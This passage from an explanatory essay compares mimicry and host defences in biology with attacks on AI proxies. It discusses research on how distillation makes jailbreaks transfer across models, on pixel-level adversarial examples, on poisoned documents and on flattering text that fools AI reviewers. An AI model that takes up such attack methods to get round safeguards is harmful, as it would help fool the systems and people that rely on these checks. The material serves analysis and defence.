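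Variation among AI models can make it less likely that one exploit fools them all, even though it doesn't necessarily reduce the average number fooled. If an exploit has a 30% chance of fooling each of ten models, it will fool three on average whether or not their weaknesses are related. But it will fool all ten 30% of the time if they are copies of one another, and only about six times in a million if their weaknesses are independent. An exploiter who can test methods beforehand will discard the ones that fail, and if the models are identical, any method that fools one will fool the rest.

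*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) explicitly makes the comparison with biology, where genetic diversity protects populations from deadly viruses. The researchers measured how many different attacks it takes to break a given share of a group of AI models. They first tested small programs that read handwritten digits. A group with varied designs and training required substantially more attacks than a group whose members differed only in their random starting points. The researchers then trained 20 varied programs further on labels from a single teacher program. Afterwards, fewer attacks could break most of the group, although the individual programs were about as robust as before.

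Next they attacked language models, trying to make them comply with harmful requests. Developers often train one AI model on the answers of a more capable one, a method called *distillation*. The table gives the average number of attacks needed to break every model in a group, before and after distillation.

| Group | Original | Trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers | Then trained on Claude Opus 4.6's answers |
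|---|---|---|---|
| Six AI models, five of them from the Qwen family | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight AI models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

These figures may exaggerate how alike the AI models became. An AI model that complies with the plain request counts as broken without any attack, so training that only weakened refusals could also lower the figures. In another group of ten small AI models, individual robustness fell by 5.3%, while the number of attacks needed to break 85% of the group fell by 15%. Weaker refusals are therefore probably not the whole explanation.

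Using AI models from different developers may add less variety than expected. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard's dataset, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models that shared a developer or basic design made more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they shared neither, so a more varied set might have to include some less accurate models.

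*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a similar problem with prompts that get round an AI model's refusals. The study took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and measured how well they carried over to another, on a scale where 1 means no loss. Pairs of models trained with the same recipe averaged 0.931 and pairs trained with different recipes averaged 0.918, so changing the recipe made little difference to how well these prompts carried over. The models' weak points varied more across prompts in general, since the 150 models in the study had an average correlation of only 0.64 with a released one.

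Some exploits work even on receivers that have almost nothing in common. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) describe the eyespots on a ringlet butterfly's wings as working on many different observers and against many backgrounds. They looked for features that fool image classifiers in the same way. One classifier was 55% confident that a picture showed a bee, but after they pasted in a traffic light, it was 97% confident that the picture showed a fly. The same type of classifier labelled a picture of a mimic octopus as a sea snake, which the octopus imitates. That is only one picture, but the disguise worked on a receiver that the octopus did not evolve to deceive.

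A shared AI model has one advantage over a population of prinias, because its developer can correct a weakness once and protect every user, while each bird has to recognise forged eggs for herself.

### Signatures or closer inspection?

Lund and colleagues found that egg signatures protect drongos even against excellent forgeries, but their finding doesn't show that hard-to-forge marks are generally a better defence than closer inspection.

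Prinias defend against cuckoo finches mainly by laying distinctive eggs, while red-faced cisticolas rely on noticing smaller differences between eggs. Spottiswoode and Stevens simulated cuckoo finches laying at random and estimated that prinias would reject 49% of the eggs and cisticolas 52%. The cisticola estimate uses only seven real cuckoo finch eggs, but the two figures don't suggest that distinctive eggs work better. Birds that notice smaller differences are also more likely to throw out an odd-looking egg of their own, and unusual colours may leave eggs less well camouflaged or less protected from the sun.

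The rattling cisticola combines both defenses: its eggs are moderately variable, and it is moderately good at spotting foreign ones. Nobody has recorded a cuckoo finch egg in its nests at the study site, and Spottiswoode and Stevens suspect that it is a former host whose defenses defeated the cuckoo finch.

Digital signatures should protect against mimicry better than egg markings do, because they are far harder to forge. A publisher signs a file with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if somebody has altered the file or signed it with a different key. *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system* explains that egg signatures work only if eggs vary between nests but look alike within a nest, and secret keys meet both conditions almost perfectly. The C2PA standard uses digital signatures for *content provenance*,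 a record of where a photograph or other file came from and how people have edited it.

Signatures would help against an exploiter who pretends to be somebody else, but few of the outsiders who exploit AI proxies need to do that. The man behind the Ballot Brief does own the site, a researcher with a flattering abstract did write the paper, and an attacker could sign all 250 poisoned documents with his own key. A signature identifies the sender. That is enough for a prinia, who only needs to know whose egg it is, but the receiver of a web page or a paper mostly needs to know whether the content is true or good.

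Provenance records are also easy to lose, since a screenshot of a signed photograph doesn't carry the signature. Most honest text on the web was never signed, so a developer that refused all unsigned text would refuse most honest senders. Provenance could still help indirectly by letting receivers check a source's past behaviour, as long as exploiters can't easily take on new identities. Requiring logins on a leaderboard is a modest step in this direction, because it makes it harder for one person to pass as thousands of voters.

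### Diverse and changing proxies

In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) recommend using a variety of proxies. Their first example is the brain, which has separate circuits for feeding, drinking and mating. Each of these activities is an imperfect proxy for evolutionary fitness, and pursuing one at the expense of the others causes harm, as in addiction.

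Kurth-Nelson and colleagues describe a population of programs that play rock-paper-scissors against each other. If every program plays rock, a mutant that plays paper will take over, then one that plays scissors, and the population can keep cycling through the three moves without improving. In a varied population, no such simple strategy wins, so the programs have to find better ones. They conclude that AI systems should differ in their objectives and in how they work, and that groups should spend time apart before they share their solutions.

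Requiring several independent proxies lets a receiver block more fakes, but it also excludes more honest work. Suppose honest work passes each of three independent tests 90% of the time and a fake passes each one 30% of the time. If the receiver requires all three, only 2.7% of fakes get through, but the share of honest work that passes drops from 90% to 73%. If a single trick works on all three tests, 30% of fakes still pass, and the receiver has refused the extra honest work without blocking any more fakes. This is a real danger for anyone who uses three AI models as judges, because the models' errors are correlated.

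Braganza and colleagues accept that using a variety of proxies can slow proxy failure, but doubt that this can prevent it. Any receiver that ranks candidates consistently has in effect combined its proxies into one number, which agents can also game. To avoid this, the receiver has to accept some inconsistency. It could give separate teams different proxies, or replace each proxy after agents have had time to respond to it but before they learn to game it.

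Such measures leave honest participants unsure what standard they will face. A leaderboard that keeps changing its method also can't easily compare this year's AI models with last year's. Vague criteria have some appeal because, as David Haig pointed out in another commentary, students find objective criteria easier to game than subjective ones. But outsiders can't easily check whether vague criteria are fair. Braganza and colleagues suspect that no single strategy will be best everywhere.

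Timing may be the hardest part for AI. Honest researchers need months to respond to a new benchmark, while the attack on AI peer review took about five minutes per paper. There may be no interval long enough for honest researchers but too short for attackers.

### T cells and adversarial examples

Perhaps the closest formal link between evolved receivers and AI comes from immunology. *Attack and defence in cellular decision-making* (Rademaker, Bengio and François, 2019) sets out a mathematical correspondence between how immune cells called T cells recognise foreign molecules and how neural networks classify images.

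A T cell has to react to a few foreign molecules among many of the body's own. It distinguishes them by how long they stay bound to its receptors. In the simplest model, the cell reacts if the average binding time, weighted toward molecules that bind more readily, is above a threshold. Molecules that bind only weakly pull the average down, so enough of them can keep the cell from reacting to a foreign one. Biologists call this *antagonism*, and some have proposed that HIV uses it to escape T cells.

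Suppose 100 foreign molecules each have a weight of 1 and a binding time of 1, so the weighted average binding time is 1. If 10,000 empty receptors then each pick up a molecule with a weight of 0.01 and a binding time of 0.01, the average becomes (100 + 1) / (100 + 100), or about 0.5. Together the new molecules roughly halve the response, although the effect of each one is negligible.

An *adversarial example* is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make an AI model misclassify it. In one standard method, the attacker changes every pixel of an image by a tiny amount, in whichever direction moves the model's score toward the wrong answer. The model can then read a handwritten 7 as a 3, although a person still sees a 7. Rademaker and colleagues applied this method to the T-cell equation and found that it produced antagonism by many weakly binding molecules.

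They also borrowed a defence from T cells, which can give long binding times much more weight, so that weak binders hardly count. The researchers did the equivalent for images by replacing each pixel's brightness x, on a scale from 0 to 1, with x⁵ / (x⁵ + 0.5⁵). A faint pixel of 0.2 becomes 0.01, and a bright one of 0.9 becomes 0.95. The defence filtered out the tiny changes, and the network recognised the digits again. An attacker could still fool the network by changing a few pixels completely. But when the researchers added a second defence that averaged neighbouring pixels, the digits that fooled the network were ambiguous to people too.

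The tests used very small networks that only had to tell one digit from another. The researchers concluded that a cell cannot be perfectly robust if all receptors are identical, as the biological model assumes.

The correspondence is also narrower than the comparison with mimicry. It covers how one receiver makes one decision, but not how common exploiters are, who bears the losses or whether the receiver's choices produce more exploiters. Antagonism also hides a true signal, whereas an orchid or a *Photuris* firefly supplies a false one. The work therefore supports the idea that evolved and artificial receivers can share a weakness and a remedy, but it isn't evidence for the five lessons.

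### How people differ from orchids

Human exploiters can plan, and they can copy a successful method at once. The mutation that silenced the crickets of Kauai took more than a decade to appear. A person can find a way to game a ranking in an afternoon and publish it, and thousands of others can use it the next day. Attackers can also adapt automatically by breeding inputs that work against a particular AI model, using the kind of evolutionary search that *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes. The long coexistence of coral snakes and their mimics is therefore weak evidence that exploitation of an AI proxy will stabilize.

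AI models may stay fixed between updates. After trying to mate with an orchid, a male bee avoids that flower, but a fixed AI reviewer can process the same flattering abstract a thousand times without learning to discount it. An exploiter can therefore keep trying different approaches until one works. The one benefit is that users can't teach a fixed model bad habits before its next update.

Developers can also replace a proxy outright, which evolution can't do. A female wasp with a new scent might attract no males, so wasps may be stuck with a signal that orchids exploit. A developer can drop user ratings and pay experts to judge answers instead, without going through a stage that works worse than the old proxy. Developers have less freedom when other people rely on the same proxy. A company that ignored a famous leaderboard would still have to deal with investors who follow it.

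Finally, the law can punish exploiters. A method of faking votes that earns $1,000 stops being worthwhile if there is a 5% chance that the authorities will catch the culprit and fine him more than $20,000. But some of the most effective methods may be legal. Publishing a partisan voter guide is an ordinary political activity, and casting honest votes on Hungarian prompts probably breaks no law. Even where the law forbids a method, the authorities have to identify the exploiter and be able to reach him, which is difficult if he is anonymous or lives abroad. Signed identities would at least make him easier to identify, and that may be a better reason to want them than the hope that they will expose false content.
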